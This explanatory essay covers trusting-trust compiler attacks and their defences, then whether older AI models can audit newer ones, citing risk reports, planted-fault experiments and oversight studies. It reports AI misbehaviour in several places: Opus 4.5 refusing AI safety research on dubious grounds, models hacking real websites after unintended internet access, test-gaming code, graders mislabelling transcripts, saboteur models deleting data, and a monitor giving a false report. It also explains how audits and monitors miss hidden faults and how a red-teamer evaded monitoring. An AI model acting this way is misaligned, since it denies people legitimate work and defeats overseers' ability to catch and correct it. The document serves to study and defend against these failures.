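Reproducible builds do not detect a trusting-trust attack by themselves. If everyone who rebuilds a program uses the same backdoored compiler, they will all get the same backdoored file. To detect the attack, somebody has to use a compiler that isn't descended from the backdoored one, or do without a ready-made compiler.

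### Seeds small enough to read

The aim of bootstrappable builds is to do without a ready-made compiler. Developers still need some existing executables, called the seed, to build a whole system from source. If they can shrink the seed until a person can read all of it, and build everything else from source, there is no ready-made compiler left that could contain a backdoor.

The developers of Guix, a Linux distribution, have taken this furthest. According to *Reduced Binary Seed Bootstrap* (2018), they started from a seed of about 250 MB of executables, which were nearly impossible to audit. They first halved the seed by replacing GCC and its companion tools, then cut it to about 60 MB. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* later announced a seed of 357 bytes, from which the distribution builds a network of more than 22,000 packages and build steps.

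The 357-byte program, hex0, reads a text file of hexadecimal digit pairs, ignores any comments, and writes out the bytes that the digits stand for. Anyone can write such a file by hand, with a comment explaining each instruction. Guix counts the seed as source because the source of hex0 corresponds almost directly to its executable.

The developers use hex0 to build hex1, a slightly better tool that lets a programmer use labels in place of some numerical addresses. Several more small tools follow, and then M2-Planet, a compiler for a simple subset of C. M2-Planet builds Mes. According to *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022), the compiler that comes with Mes builds tcc, and tcc builds an old version of GCC, which eventually leads to the current GCC. Guix also builds its Java, Rust and OCaml compilers from source.

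The defence company Helsing reviewed a 256-byte version of the hex0 seed. According to Helsing's *Trusting trust*, 84 of the bytes are headers that tell Linux how to load the program, and the other 172 are code. The reviewers made 121 checks, all of which passed, and found that the program makes only the five requests to the operating system that its job requires. They then examined the next few tools in the chain and compared each with two other versions of the same program. They found no backdoors but found some small faults. For example, some tools do not check whether a file opened successfully, and one instruction had a misleading name.

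Helsing also points out that hex0 reproduces itself when given its own source. This is a useful check, but Thompson's backdoored compiler reproduced itself too. The seed is trustworthy because a person can account for every byte of it.

A build from a readable seed still requires trust in the existing operating system and processor it runs on. Helsing ran its build with a copy of the package manager Nix that it had compiled with an ordinary inherited compiler. The company says it still has to rebuild Nix inside the new system and compare the results. A tiny seed also does not show that all of the source code between it and a modern compiler, of which there is a great deal, is harmless.

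Bootstrapping and diverse double-compiling work well together. Bootstrapping reduces the amount of machine code that people have to trust, and they can check the remaining executables with diverse double-compiling, as the developers of Mes did.

### Other tools and the hardware

The attack through `strip`, the utility that removes unneeded information from finished programs, raises a problem for some of these defences. In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, Malka and colleagues replaced one of roughly twenty ready-made programs in the seed of NixOS, a Linux distribution based on Nix, and then built a complete graphical installer. Of the 3,791 programs they could run from the command line, 3,790 printed the message that showed infection. The exception was Firefox, whose build instructions disable `strip`. The installer still passed all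 of the distribution's usual tests for it.

The attack is also less fragile than Thompson's, because the altered `strip` does not read source code, so rewording a line cannot stop it. It checks whether it is running under the name `strip` and, if so, adds its payload to the finished files it receives, including the next copy of `strip`. A tool can support this kind of attack if it is in the seed, modifies a new copy of itself during the build, and passes the same job to that copy. Malka and colleagues found one other utility in the NixOS build that meets all three conditions, and two more that could plausibly meet them.

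Researchers argue that neither reproducible builds nor diverse double-compiling would catch an attack carried by `strip`. A rebuild from the same seed reproduces the same infected files. In diverse double-compiling, the tester changes the compiler but uses the same `strip` on both sides, so both files contain the payload and match.

They are right about rebuilding from the same seed. They are right about diverse double-compiling only if the test changes nothing except the compiler. Wheeler's dissertation already covers the wider case, where the tester can count `strip`, the assembler or even the whole operating system as part of the "compiler" under test, and rebuild all of it from a different trusted system. *X*₂ would then have no payload and would not match the infected original. But in his own GCC trial, Wheeler left the assembler, the linker (which joins the pieces of a program together)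 and the operating system outside the test, so he could have missed a backdoor in any of them.

Joe Buck (2021) explains in *What about the linker?*, a comment on the news site LWN, that programmers have been able to rebuild GCC together with its assembler and linker for about thirty years. He argues that if they start from several unrelated compilers, they can show that any surviving attack of Thompson's kind would have to be in every C compiler ever made.

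A tiny seed also helps, because it contains no ready-made `strip` for an attacker to replace. NixOS has since reportedly moved its builds for ordinary PCs to a 181-byte seed.

Hardware is harder to check than software, and clean software will not help if the processor itself contains a backdoor. In principle, a tester could apply diverse double-compiling to the tools that design and make chips, but the tester would need a way to tell whether two chips are the same. This is difficult because real chips have small random defects, and looking inside one takes specialised equipment. Wheeler cites a 2019 report of an X-ray technique that may eventually let designers compare a finished chip with its plans without damaging it. Chip designers also often use components whose internal layout they have no legal right to see.

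Wheeler thinks self-reproducing attacks on hardware are much less likely than those on software, mainly because an attacker who can tamper with chips has easier options. Running the test on different types of processor gives some protection, because one backdoor would have to work on all of them. Defenders can also build a computer from programmable chips, whose manufacturer doesn't know what circuit the customer will load. Gabriel Somlo has made one that runs Linux and can rebuild its own software and circuit design. In 2020 it ran at about 65 MHz, far slower than an ordinary computer, but *T* does not have to be fast.

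## The case for letting an earlier model audit its successor

Wheeler advises checking a new compiler with a much older one, and an AI company can apply the same idea to its models. It can keep a frozen copy of a model it released some time ago and use that copy to read a new model's transcripts, score its behaviour and review the code it writes.

An old model is weak at deception and has a long record of use, which are both advantages in an auditor. Its successor also cannot have altered its weights, because the company saved them before the successor existed.

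The protection against tampering covers only the weights, though. An auditor also needs instructions, software that collects the transcripts, and filters that determine which warnings reach a person, and newer models may have written parts of all these. In April, Anthropic named interference with the later filtering stage of its monitoring system as an attack that could do great damage quickly. A company would have to freeze the auditing software too, or have people check every change to it. Freezing the auditor also doesn't remove any influence the old model had on the new one by helping to write its training data.

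### Could the old model have been hiding something?

Hiding a bad aim for months takes skill, and Anthropic tests its models for several of the skills involved.

One relevant ability is planning without writing the plan down. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, found that Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, could solve, without writing out any reasoning, about half of the maths problems that would take a person around three minutes. A long and complicated deception would need more thought than that, and either model would probably have had to write some of its reasoning where staff could read it.

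A deceptive model also has to keep secrets. For the April risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave several models a password and told them never to reveal it. An investigator model then tried to extract it over long conversations, and no recent model reliably kept it secret.

A model might deliberately misbehave so rarely that nobody noticed. To test whether models could do this, Anthropic asked them to perform a harmless action at a specified low rate. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 could do it when the prompt contained an obvious source of randomness, such as an identification code, or explained a method. Under more realistic conditions, every model Anthropic tested stopped performing the action entirely.

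These results are reassuring about models of that generation, but a model could fail such tests on purpose to look harmless. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely. Older models are usually worse at concealment, but Opus 4.6 did better than the newer and much more capable Mythos Preview at both keeping the password and acting at a set rate.

### What the continuity argument covers

The continuity argument is that earlier models were too weak to hide a coherent bad aim, so their clean record is evidence that a similar new model has no such aim either. A model with a coherent bad aim pursues it in most of what it does, so millions of ordinary conversations are good evidence against one. Context-dependent misalignment, of which a backdoor is an extreme example, appears only in particular circumstances. Those conversations provide very little evidence about it if its trigger occurred in none of them.

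Anthropic points out that a model that misbehaves only very rarely can still help to audit others, provided its failures are independent of theirs. A rare fault in the auditor then spoils the audit only if it appears on the same transcripts as the target's fault. The failures would not be independent if they shared a trigger, such as a phrase that made the target misbehave and also made the auditor ignore the misbehavior.

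The February report supports the argument by comparing behaviour before and after release. If earlier models had behaved well only while Anthropic was testing them, their behaviour should have changed in at least some cases once the public was using them. Anthropic saw no major change. For instance, Claude Sonnet 3.7's habit of writing code that merely satisfied the tests had appeared before release. The closest to an exception was Opus 4.5, which sometimes gave dubious reasons for refusing to help with AI safety research. Anthropic had not noticed this, but AISI found it before the public release.

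Anthropic has never assumed that trust in one model automatically carries over to the next. Anthropic (2025), a pilot report based mainly on Claude Opus 4, extended its conclusions to Opus 4.1 but not to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. The February report also lists changes that would cast doubt on whether its conclusions apply to a later model. These include fine-tuning with at least five times as many reinforcement learning attempts as the previous model had, and a gain in reasoning equal to three months of progress at the early-2025 rate.

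### After a large jump

In April, Anthropic still thought the continuity argument gave some evidence, despite the large jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. But it ranked the argument last of three reasons for confidence in the training process, behind its monitoring of the training data and its finding that the training tasks did not encourage models to seek power.

A large jump in capability weakens the argument, because the same training process may affect a more capable model differently. Anthropic's experiments with deliberately misaligned models also become less relevant, because most of them used much weaker models. In one, researchers gave a Claude Haiku 3.5 model a hidden aim, and it readily confessed until intensive further training stopped it. A more capable model might need less training to hide such an aim.

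Mythos Preview was also somewhat better at concealment. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, earlier models succeeded about 0% of the time when they wrote out long reasoning, while Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. That rate is still low, but it matters when Mythos Preview is used to audit its successor, because the argument for using it will depend on its having been too weak to hide a bad aim.

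Newer models also have a smaller public record. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 to everyone, but gave Mythos Preview to only a limited group of customers and has kept Model 2 inside the company. Anthropic staff use these models heavily, which somewhat strengthens the case for using them as auditors. But if that case depends on many outsiders having used the model, it is stronger for Opus 4.6 than for either of the others.

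Anthropic used the continuity argument again in August, for Mythos 5 and Model 2. The blogger thezvi, in the critical commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, says Model 2 was a smaller step up than Mythos Preview had been, which should help the argument. But Axios quotes Anthropic as being less confident in one of its assessments of Model 2 because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The argument relies on small steps, so it is weaker when the company has trouble measuring them.

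thezvi also doubts that Anthropic would notice warning signs. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records. This doesn't show that any model had a hidden aim. But "we would have seen something" is weaker evidence from a company that missed a large and fairly visible problem.

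OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a comparable surprise in July, involving an internal model that OpenAI had trained to work on tasks for a long time. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to write new evaluations. The model's persistence gave it more chances to do something unwanted, so tests suited to its predecessors predicted its behavior poorly.

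### Older Claude models as graders

Anthropic relies heavily on older models to check newer ones. Opus 4.5 and earlier models conducted and scored parts of the alignment audit of Opus 4.6. By April, Opus 4.6 was monitoring Mythos Preview's work inside the company. In August, thezvi reports, Opus 4.6 was still reading the newer models' answers and written reasoning, while Opus 4.8 also read many of the prompts and reviewed changes to the company's code. After further filtering, researchers themselves read about 50 flagged sessions a week.

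The auditor is not always an older model. Before training, Anthropic has a model score every practice task for whether it might encourage a model to seek power. Opus 4.5 scored the tasks for Opus 4.6, but an early version of Mythos Preview scored the tasks for Mythos Preview itself. A model scoring the tasks for its own training has none of the advantages of an older auditor. Neither Opus 4.5 nor the early Mythos Preview gave any task more than 18 out of 100, and in April staff checked every task that scored above 5 and found nothing worrying.

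The grading would be of little use if the graders were covering up for the models they graded, which Anthropic calls collusion. Anthropic thinks collusion is unlikely, mainly because researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from the most important checks. They chose a substantial minority of these transcripts at random, by keyword search, or by other methods that did not depend on a model's scores. They found few important misses and no sign that a grader had tampered with its scores. This is good evidence because it does not require trust in any model, although tens of hours cover only a small part of the material. In February, Anthropic said that staff had read only a handful of the SHADE-Arena transcripts.

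Anthropic also ran a small number of honeypot tests, in which Mythos Preview monitored another copy of itself and had a tempting chance to overlook the copy's bad behaviour. It did nothing concerning. Opus 4.6 did most of the grading, so Mythos Preview was not judging its own honesty. That was a sensible use of an older model, but the test is still partly circular because a Claude model supplied much of the evidence that Claude models do not cover for each other. Anthropic adds that a model wrote the scenarios and that they were probably not very realistic.

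Less direct evidence comes from tests in which Anthropic told models that they were grading their own work. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 showed effectively no favouritism, while Sonnet 4.5 showed a little when the quality of the work was a matter of opinion.

Some evidence points the other way. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, leading AI models mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. This shows that a grader could cheat without anyone training it to, which is a good reason to keep people checking a random sample. The scenarios were experimental, however, so they do not show that Anthropic's graders do the same in real audits.

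Anthropic, which relies on older models as graders, seems to treat their age and record as supporting evidence. In February, the company wrote that its trust in the graders came mainly from dozens of hours of human review, and that Opus 4.5's good record gave only "some assurance" against subtle sabotage.

### Iterated amplification

The idea of using weaker, trusted systems to oversee stronger ones dates back to at least 2018, when Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed a version called iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They wanted a way to train models on questions too hard for a person to judge directly.

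A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to several copies of the current model, and combines the answers. Training then teaches the model to produce the combined answer on its own. In the next round, the person works with copies of the improved model and can take on harder questions. The person and the copies oversee the training together, and as a group they should always be more capable than the single model being trained. Christiano and colleagues tried this on simple algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a program in place of the person. The models learned to solve the problems without seeing the correct answers.

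The same approach could help an older model audit a stronger one. Many copies of Opus 4.6 could each examine a small part of a long transcript and pool their findings. This would work best on faults visible within a single part. If a model did something harmful in twenty steps that each looked innocent, every copy might honestly report that its own step was fine.

Iterated amplification depends on each round preserving the good qualities of the one before. Small errors could build up, which is also the main worry about letting each new model audit its successor.

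### One fixed auditor or a chain

A company could have one trusted model audit every later generation, or it could use a chain, in which each model that passes its audit becomes the auditor of the next. Anthropic's practice has elements of both. Opus 4.5 helped audit Opus 4.6, and more recently Mythos 5 scored Mythos 5.1, which looks like a chain. But Opus 4.6 remained a monitor from April to August while the models it watched changed.

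An example with invented numbers shows how the designs compare. Suppose the first auditor is sound, each new generation has a 5% chance of a hidden fault, a sound auditor detects 80% of faults, and the company fixes every fault it finds before release. The chance that a generation has a fault and the auditor misses it is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%. The chance of no missed faults in ten generations is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, which leaves a 9.6% chance of at least one.

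This figure is the same for both designs, because every auditor in the chain is sound until the first miss. After that, the designs can differ a great deal, because a faulty model goes into use in both but audits the next generation only in the chain. The table gives the chance that the tenth model has a fault that the audits missed, assuming the worst case, in which a faulty auditor approves everything.

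| After a miss | Fixed auditor | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| The fault does not pass to later models | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| The fault passes to every later model, and a fixed auditor has a new 80% chance of finding it each time | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| The fault passes to every later model, and a fixed auditor can never see this kind of fault | 9.6% | 9.6% |

If faults do not pass from one model to the next, a chain is almost as safe as a fixed auditor. A faulty auditor approves any successor, but that successor has a 95% chance of being sound, and it then takes over as auditor. If faults do pass on, a chain never recovers without outside help, because each faulty auditor approves a faulty successor. A fixed auditor will probably find the fault a generation or two later, unless it has a permanent blind spot.

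The example so far favors the fixed auditor because it assumes that an old model stays just as good at auditing ever more capable ones. Suppose instead that its detection rate falls by five percentage points with each generation, from 80% for the first to 35% for the tenth. The chance that at least one newly arising fault slips through then rises from 9.6% to about 19%. If faults also pass from each model to the next, and the old auditor still has a separate chance of finding them each time, the tenth model has a 6.8% chance of an undetected fault. That is still lower than the chain's 9.6%, but the advantage is much smaller, and a faster decline would reverse it.

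A company could therefore run both designs together and have people review the cases where the old and new auditors disagree. Anthropic came fairly close to this in August when it used Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 as monitors, although the two models did not read exactly the same material.

The example also assumes that the company removes each fault it finds. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on its alignment strategy, proposes auditing a model at several points during fine-tuning. If an audit finds a problem, the company looks for the cause, goes back as far as necessary and trains again. Repeated audits may start to select for models that can pass them. Suppose the company misunderstands the cause, so every new attempt is also faulty, and the auditor has an independent 80% chance of catching each one. The chance that a faulty model passes within five attempts is 67%.

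Anthropic's answer is to use half a dozen or more largely independent checks, such as studies of the model's internals, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring after release. According to the essay, a company with excellent versions of all of them might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, but with only two or three checks, a handful of attempts could be too many. An older model that scores transcripts would be only one of these checks, which seems right given how much the example depends on the older model's blind spots.

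### Trust scores change between generations

One objection is that good behaviour in one generation does not carry forward to the next. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on three successive generations of four lines of open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). They gave all twelve models the same five tests, which covered truthfulness, social bias, stereotypes, toxic language and when to refuse a request. Each test had 200 questions, asked in three formats.

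Test scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points, up or down, from one generation to the next. The researchers estimate that chance alone would have produced an average difference of about 2.2 points. Scores fell in 47.5% of the comparisons. Qwen's truthfulness score, for example, rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%. Growth in model size does not explain these changes, since they still averaged 7.7 points when the size stayed the same.

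All the models in the study were small, and the researchers ran them in compressed form. They altered four of the five tests from their standard versions and did not check how much the results depended on the choice of questions. Fan and colleagues say their findings should not be extended to larger or closed models without new measurements.

Even so, they make it hard to defend skipping an audit because the previous model passed. Fan and colleagues recommend testing each significant new release again, and an older model can do this even if it does not resemble the new one. Anthropic's February rule similarly calls for at least a partial new audit after nearly any new fine-tuning, except for small patches that use less than 5% of the original fine-tuning compute and should not change the behaviour in question.

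The study is more of a problem for the continuity argument, which depends on successive models being alike. It weakens that argument only to a limited extent, because a model's score on a bias test can change by eight points without the model acquiring a secret aim. But it shows that models with the same name and developer can differ considerably in ways nobody announced.

In a chain, each newly approved model that takes over as auditor may also apply different standards from the old one, even if it is honest. The company would need to test each new auditor on transcripts that people have already judged and compare its scores with the old auditor's. A fixed auditor's weights don't change, so the company can keep using the results of earlier tests on the same kind of transcript.

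## Whether an older auditor can detect what a newer model hides

A frozen auditor applies the same standards every year, but that helps only if it can still find faults in far more capable models. Researchers test auditors by planting a fault in a model and checking whether the audit finds it. Anthropic has done this several times, with mostly good results, but these tests provide little evidence about auditors older than their targets.

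### How an automated audit works

The audit of Mythos Preview worked much like the later audit of Mythos 5.1, with an investigator model provoking the target and a judge model scoring each session. Anthropic ran 2,300 sessions from about 1,150 scenario descriptions. To make a situation convincing, the investigator could draw on a library of material about AI safety, recent news and how Anthropic's staff use Claude.

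The judge scores the target on behaviors such as deceiving the user, trying to preserve itself, or remarking that the situation might be a test. Anthropic then compares the averages with those of earlier models. In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. The averages are useful only for such comparisons. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that the absolute level of the averages depends on the mix of scenarios, which is arbitrary and deliberately hostile.

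Anthropic has published a similar tool, *Petri*, that anyone can use. Anthropic keeps its own test scenarios private because future models might otherwise be trained on them and learn to recognise the tests.

Such an audit can miss a hidden fault at several points. The investigator may never create the situation that triggers it, or the judge may read the bad behaviour and fail to recognise it as bad. Even if both succeed, the finding may be lost when software condenses thousands of sessions into one report.

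### Tests with planted faults

Anthropic's April risk update describes five exercises with models that have a deliberately planted fault. Researchers call these "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists study.

In the earliest major exercise, human investigators examined a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim and found it. This is the only major exercise in which Anthropic worked extensively to make the fault hard to discover. The company later gave the same challenge to an AI investigator. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent succeeded 13% of the time, partly because it tended to stick to its first guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Both figures may be too high, since Anthropic had used the same challenge while developing the agent.

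For the second exercise, Anthropic instructed Sonnet 3.5 to display ten odd behaviours. An agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel uncovered seven of them. According to the April update, no people took part, but Anthropic's original account said that a person has to review the many suspicious transcripts the agent produces. So the agent elicited the seven behaviours by itself, but a person still had to identify them in the transcripts. One of the three behaviours it missed was a form of sandbagging in which a model quietly does worse research than it could, which is easy to confuse with ordinary lack of skill. It is the only one of the three that Anthropic considers relevant to catastrophic risk.

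The third exercise used four variants of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic had made subtly misaligned by altering its normal training process in realistic ways. The automated audit ranked all four as less well aligned than their baselines. A short manual review also found deception in all four that was serious enough to start a major investigation. Anthropic's training had made the baselines behave badly too, though less so. This is a good result, but in a real audit there is no well-aligned version of the target to compare it with.

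Treutlein and colleagues ran the fourth exercise on five variants of Sonnet 4.5, all with knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. Three had learned to sabotage that work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but nobody had trained them to hide it. The auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 scenario descriptions. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He identified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the others.

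Working alone, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had found clear evidence against the other two and almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but the overall report omitted this evidence. The saboteurs also didn't stand out in the average scores, because all five models behaved erratically. All three would have been obvious in a comparison with the ordinary Sonnet 4.5. A better way of summarising the agent's findings might therefore have helped more than a cleverer auditor.

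One of the harmless variants also gave a clearly false and misleading report when the investigator had it act as a monitor, so a model without a planted fault may not be an honest auditor.

The fifth organism added bugs to code under particular conditions. Anthropic chose this behaviour because it would be hard for an audit to detect, and the audit missed it. Anthropic says this fits its view that audits may miss behaviour that rarely or never occurs in the situations they cover. The company's monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour, and its checks on training data flagged the data that had produced it.

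How easily an auditor can catch a model deliberately given a hidden behaviour depends heavily on how researchers trained it. In AuditBench, a set of 56 such models, those that learned a behaviour from documents describing it were easier to catch than those that learned it from examples. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a test on clinical models with planted biases, such as those about race, gender or age. An auditor that could only question the models identified a bias more often when the model mentioned it more readily (the correlation was 0.79). Tools for examining the models' internals helped with some biases, but one tool made the results worse for age. Catching models that readily mention their biases is therefore weak evidence that an auditor could catch a model that doesn't reveal what it hides.

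### Which model did the auditing?

Anthropic's April summary names most of the targets but not the models that audited them, and Treutlein and colleagues do not name the model behind their auditing agent. The dates give some clues about the auditors. Anthropic developed the agents in the first two rows for its work on Claude 4 in 2025, while the Sonnet 3.5 target dates from October 2024.

| Target | Auditor | Result | Was the auditor older? |
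|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim | People, and later an AI investigator | People found it; the AI succeeded in 13% of attempts, or 42% with pooling | The AI was probably newer |
| Sonnet 3.5 with ten odd behaviours | An agent from the Claude 4 audit | 7 of 10 | Probably newer |
| Four misaligned variants of Sonnet 4 | Automated audit, with a brief manual review | All four ranked below their baselines | Not stated |
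| Three Sonnet 4.5 saboteurs | A person with an auditing agent | 3 of 3; the agent alone exposed 1 | Not stated |
| The organism with conditional bugs | Anthropic's alignment audit | Missed | Not stated |

None of the five exercises clearly tested an older AI auditor on a newer target. Until Mythos Preview, Anthropic had always used an earlier model as the investigator in its real audits, but nobody knows what faults those targets had, so these audits cannot show how many the older auditors missed.

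### Opus 4.6 against Mythos Preview

Two other tests come closer. In the first, Anthropic audited Mythos Preview twice, once with Opus 4.6 as investigator and judge and once with Mythos Preview examining itself. Anthropic had previously avoided self-examination, in case a model graded its own behaviour too kindly. It made an exception because Mythos Preview was a far better investigator, bringing out surprising and worrying behaviour more effectively and in more realistic scenarios.

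The two audits differed in their detailed findings but agreed on how Mythos Preview compared with earlier models. Neither audit rated it significantly better than an earlier model on any measure where the other rated it significantly worse. An older auditor therefore seems good enough to rank models on their usual behaviour, but it finds less of their unusual behaviour, which matters most when a model is hiding something. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both auditors could have missed the same hidden fault.

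The second test covered monitoring, in which the auditor reads what the target has already done and does not have to provoke the behavior. Anthropic gave its Opus 4.6 monitor 69 transcripts in which Mythos Preview had completed a secret side task. An early version of the monitor, which had to answer without reasoning first, flagged 70% of them. A later version, which could write out its reasoning, flagged 93%. It also flagged more ordinary internal traffic, 1% instead of 0.3%, which left more for the later filtering stages to process.

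This is the best evidence so far that an older model can catch a newer one, and it suggests that extra thinking time can make up for part of the gap. But researchers had told Mythos Preview to perform the side tasks, and the monitor could read its written reasoning. The monitor did much worse against a human tester from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system. It caught almost none of the attacks that used the tester's best strategy.

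### From weak teachers to nested oversight

Early research on weak models supervising strong ones focused on training. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers, including mistakes, from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 did much better than the weaker model. When the researchers also rewarded GPT-4 for sticking to its own confident answers, it performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on these tasks. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

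GPT-4 already had most of the knowledge it needed, so the weak teacher only had to elicit it. That is promising for training a model that isn't resisting. An auditor has a harder job because it must notice the fault itself, and the target may be trying to hide it.

Other researchers extended the idea to vision models and worked out some of the theory. Another line of work studied contests between an overseer and a model that wants to defeat it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four such games against each other:

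- **Mafia:** five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
- **Debate:** a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
- **Backdoor Code:** an inspector looks for a backdoor in a short program.
- **Wargames:** a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company.

Engels and colleagues used the results to give each model two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. The ratings follow the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is:

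`p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))`

Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer 200 points behind wins about 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins about 9%.

Engels and colleagues distinguish a model's skill at a game from its general ability, for which they used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. They describe skill as flat until a player has the minimum ability the game requires, then rising in a straight line, and leveling off when more ability no longer helps. The slope can be steeper for overseers than for opponents, or the reverse.

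In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks one that is stronger still. This is the chain of auditors again, with the gap in ability made explicit. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step:

`P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ`

Each added step narrows the gaps but creates another chance to fail. The table applies the formula to an invented case. The final target is 800 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill for both sides.

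| Number of steps | Game favours neither side | Overseer is 400 points better when ability is equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33.3% |
| 10 | Under 0.1% | 23.0% |

If the game favours neither side, extra steps only make things worse. If it favours the overseer, four steps are best here and ten are too many. A single auditor that a company keeps for many generations is always in the top row, and its total gap grows with every release.

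Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success in their actual games when the final target is 400 points ahead in general ability and the overseers use the best number of steps. On Chatbot Arena, a lead of 400 points means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. The estimates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

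These percentages are poor predictions for real audits. The games are simple, the models schemed only because the researchers told them to, and the estimates for several steps assume that the result of one step doesn't affect the next. The comparisons between the two sides are more useful. In Mafia, general ability improved detection more than deception. In Backdoor Code, it helped the attackers more, but only because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. Once a backdoor worked, one from a stronger model was no more likely to fool the inspector. An older auditor's chance of success therefore depends on the type of fault as well as the size of the gap in ability.

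### METR's doubts

Outside reviewers have questioned how much Anthropic's audits can detect even without a large gap between the auditor and the model. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about the alignment assessment's sensitivity, meaning how reliably the assessment finds a fault that is present.

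METR's first reason was that Opus 4.6 might have noticed it was being tested and behaved differently, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. The second was that METR knew of some minor misbehaviour the assessment had not caught, and suspected there was more. METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

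In addition to what Anthropic had published, METR used nonpublic evidence and its own measurements of how long a software task Opus 4.6 could handle. METR had reacted similarly to the 2025 pilot report. Both METR and an internal Anthropic team accepted that report's risk level, but Anthropic acknowledged that they doubted parts of its argument and evidence.

By April, Anthropic had partly addressed evaluation awareness. Its main safeguard was to study Mythos Preview's real work inside the company, where the model was not being tested. It also suppressed signals inside the model that are associated with recognising a test. Mythos Preview then became somewhat more willing to follow harmful instructions and help with misuse, but Anthropic saw only limited effects on deception and power-seeking, which is mildly reassuring. However, Anthropic did not suppress these signals in its most realistic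 sessions, and it has no direct evidence that doing so would expose a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

METR's point about public use supports choosing old models as auditors, since they have the longest records of it. But its point about sensitivity weakens the argument from their past audits. If audits miss minor faults in today's models, a clean audit from two years ago is also weaker evidence that the old model was sound.

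### Backdoors that no test can find

Some faults would go undetected whether the auditor was older or newer than the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that someone who controls a model's training can add a backdoor that no practical number of queries will reveal. Even an auditor who could query both the clean and the backdoored versions could not find an input on which they differed in any practical amount of time. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, because an auditor who could find such an input could also forge a signature.

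That result applies to auditors who can only query the model. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved, under further cryptographic assumptions, that a backdoor in certain simple types of network can stay hidden from someone who has all the weights and the training data. They did not prove this for large language models.

The theorem concerns a skilled attacker who deliberately builds the backdoor. A bad habit that a model picks up by accident need not be so well hidden. The theorem also does not favour newer auditors over older ones, because greater ability does not make an infeasible search feasible. Monitoring still has some value, because using the backdoor has to produce some behaviour, which a monitor may recognise as harmful.

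A simpler attack may be enough. Researchers reported in 2026 that audits that only question the model can miss a narrow secret loyalty, which is a hidden tendency to serve one person or group in a limited range of situations.

### Trust against ability

We can more safely assume that an older model is benign, but it is also a weaker auditor. This tradeoff is hard to avoid because planning several steps ahead and predicting what others will notice help a model both to deceive and to detect deception.

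Anthropic's case for its newest models still depends on those models being poor at deception. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a commentary on the company's August risk report, the report's most important claim is that models are unlikely to have strong abilities to evade oversight. If new models develop those abilities, Anthropic will have more reason to rely on older models, but the older models will also be furthest behind the new ones at that point.

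It may also be hard to tell how far an older auditor is behind a newer model. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic judged whether Opus 4.6 could easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers mainly from a survey of 16 staff members. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative.

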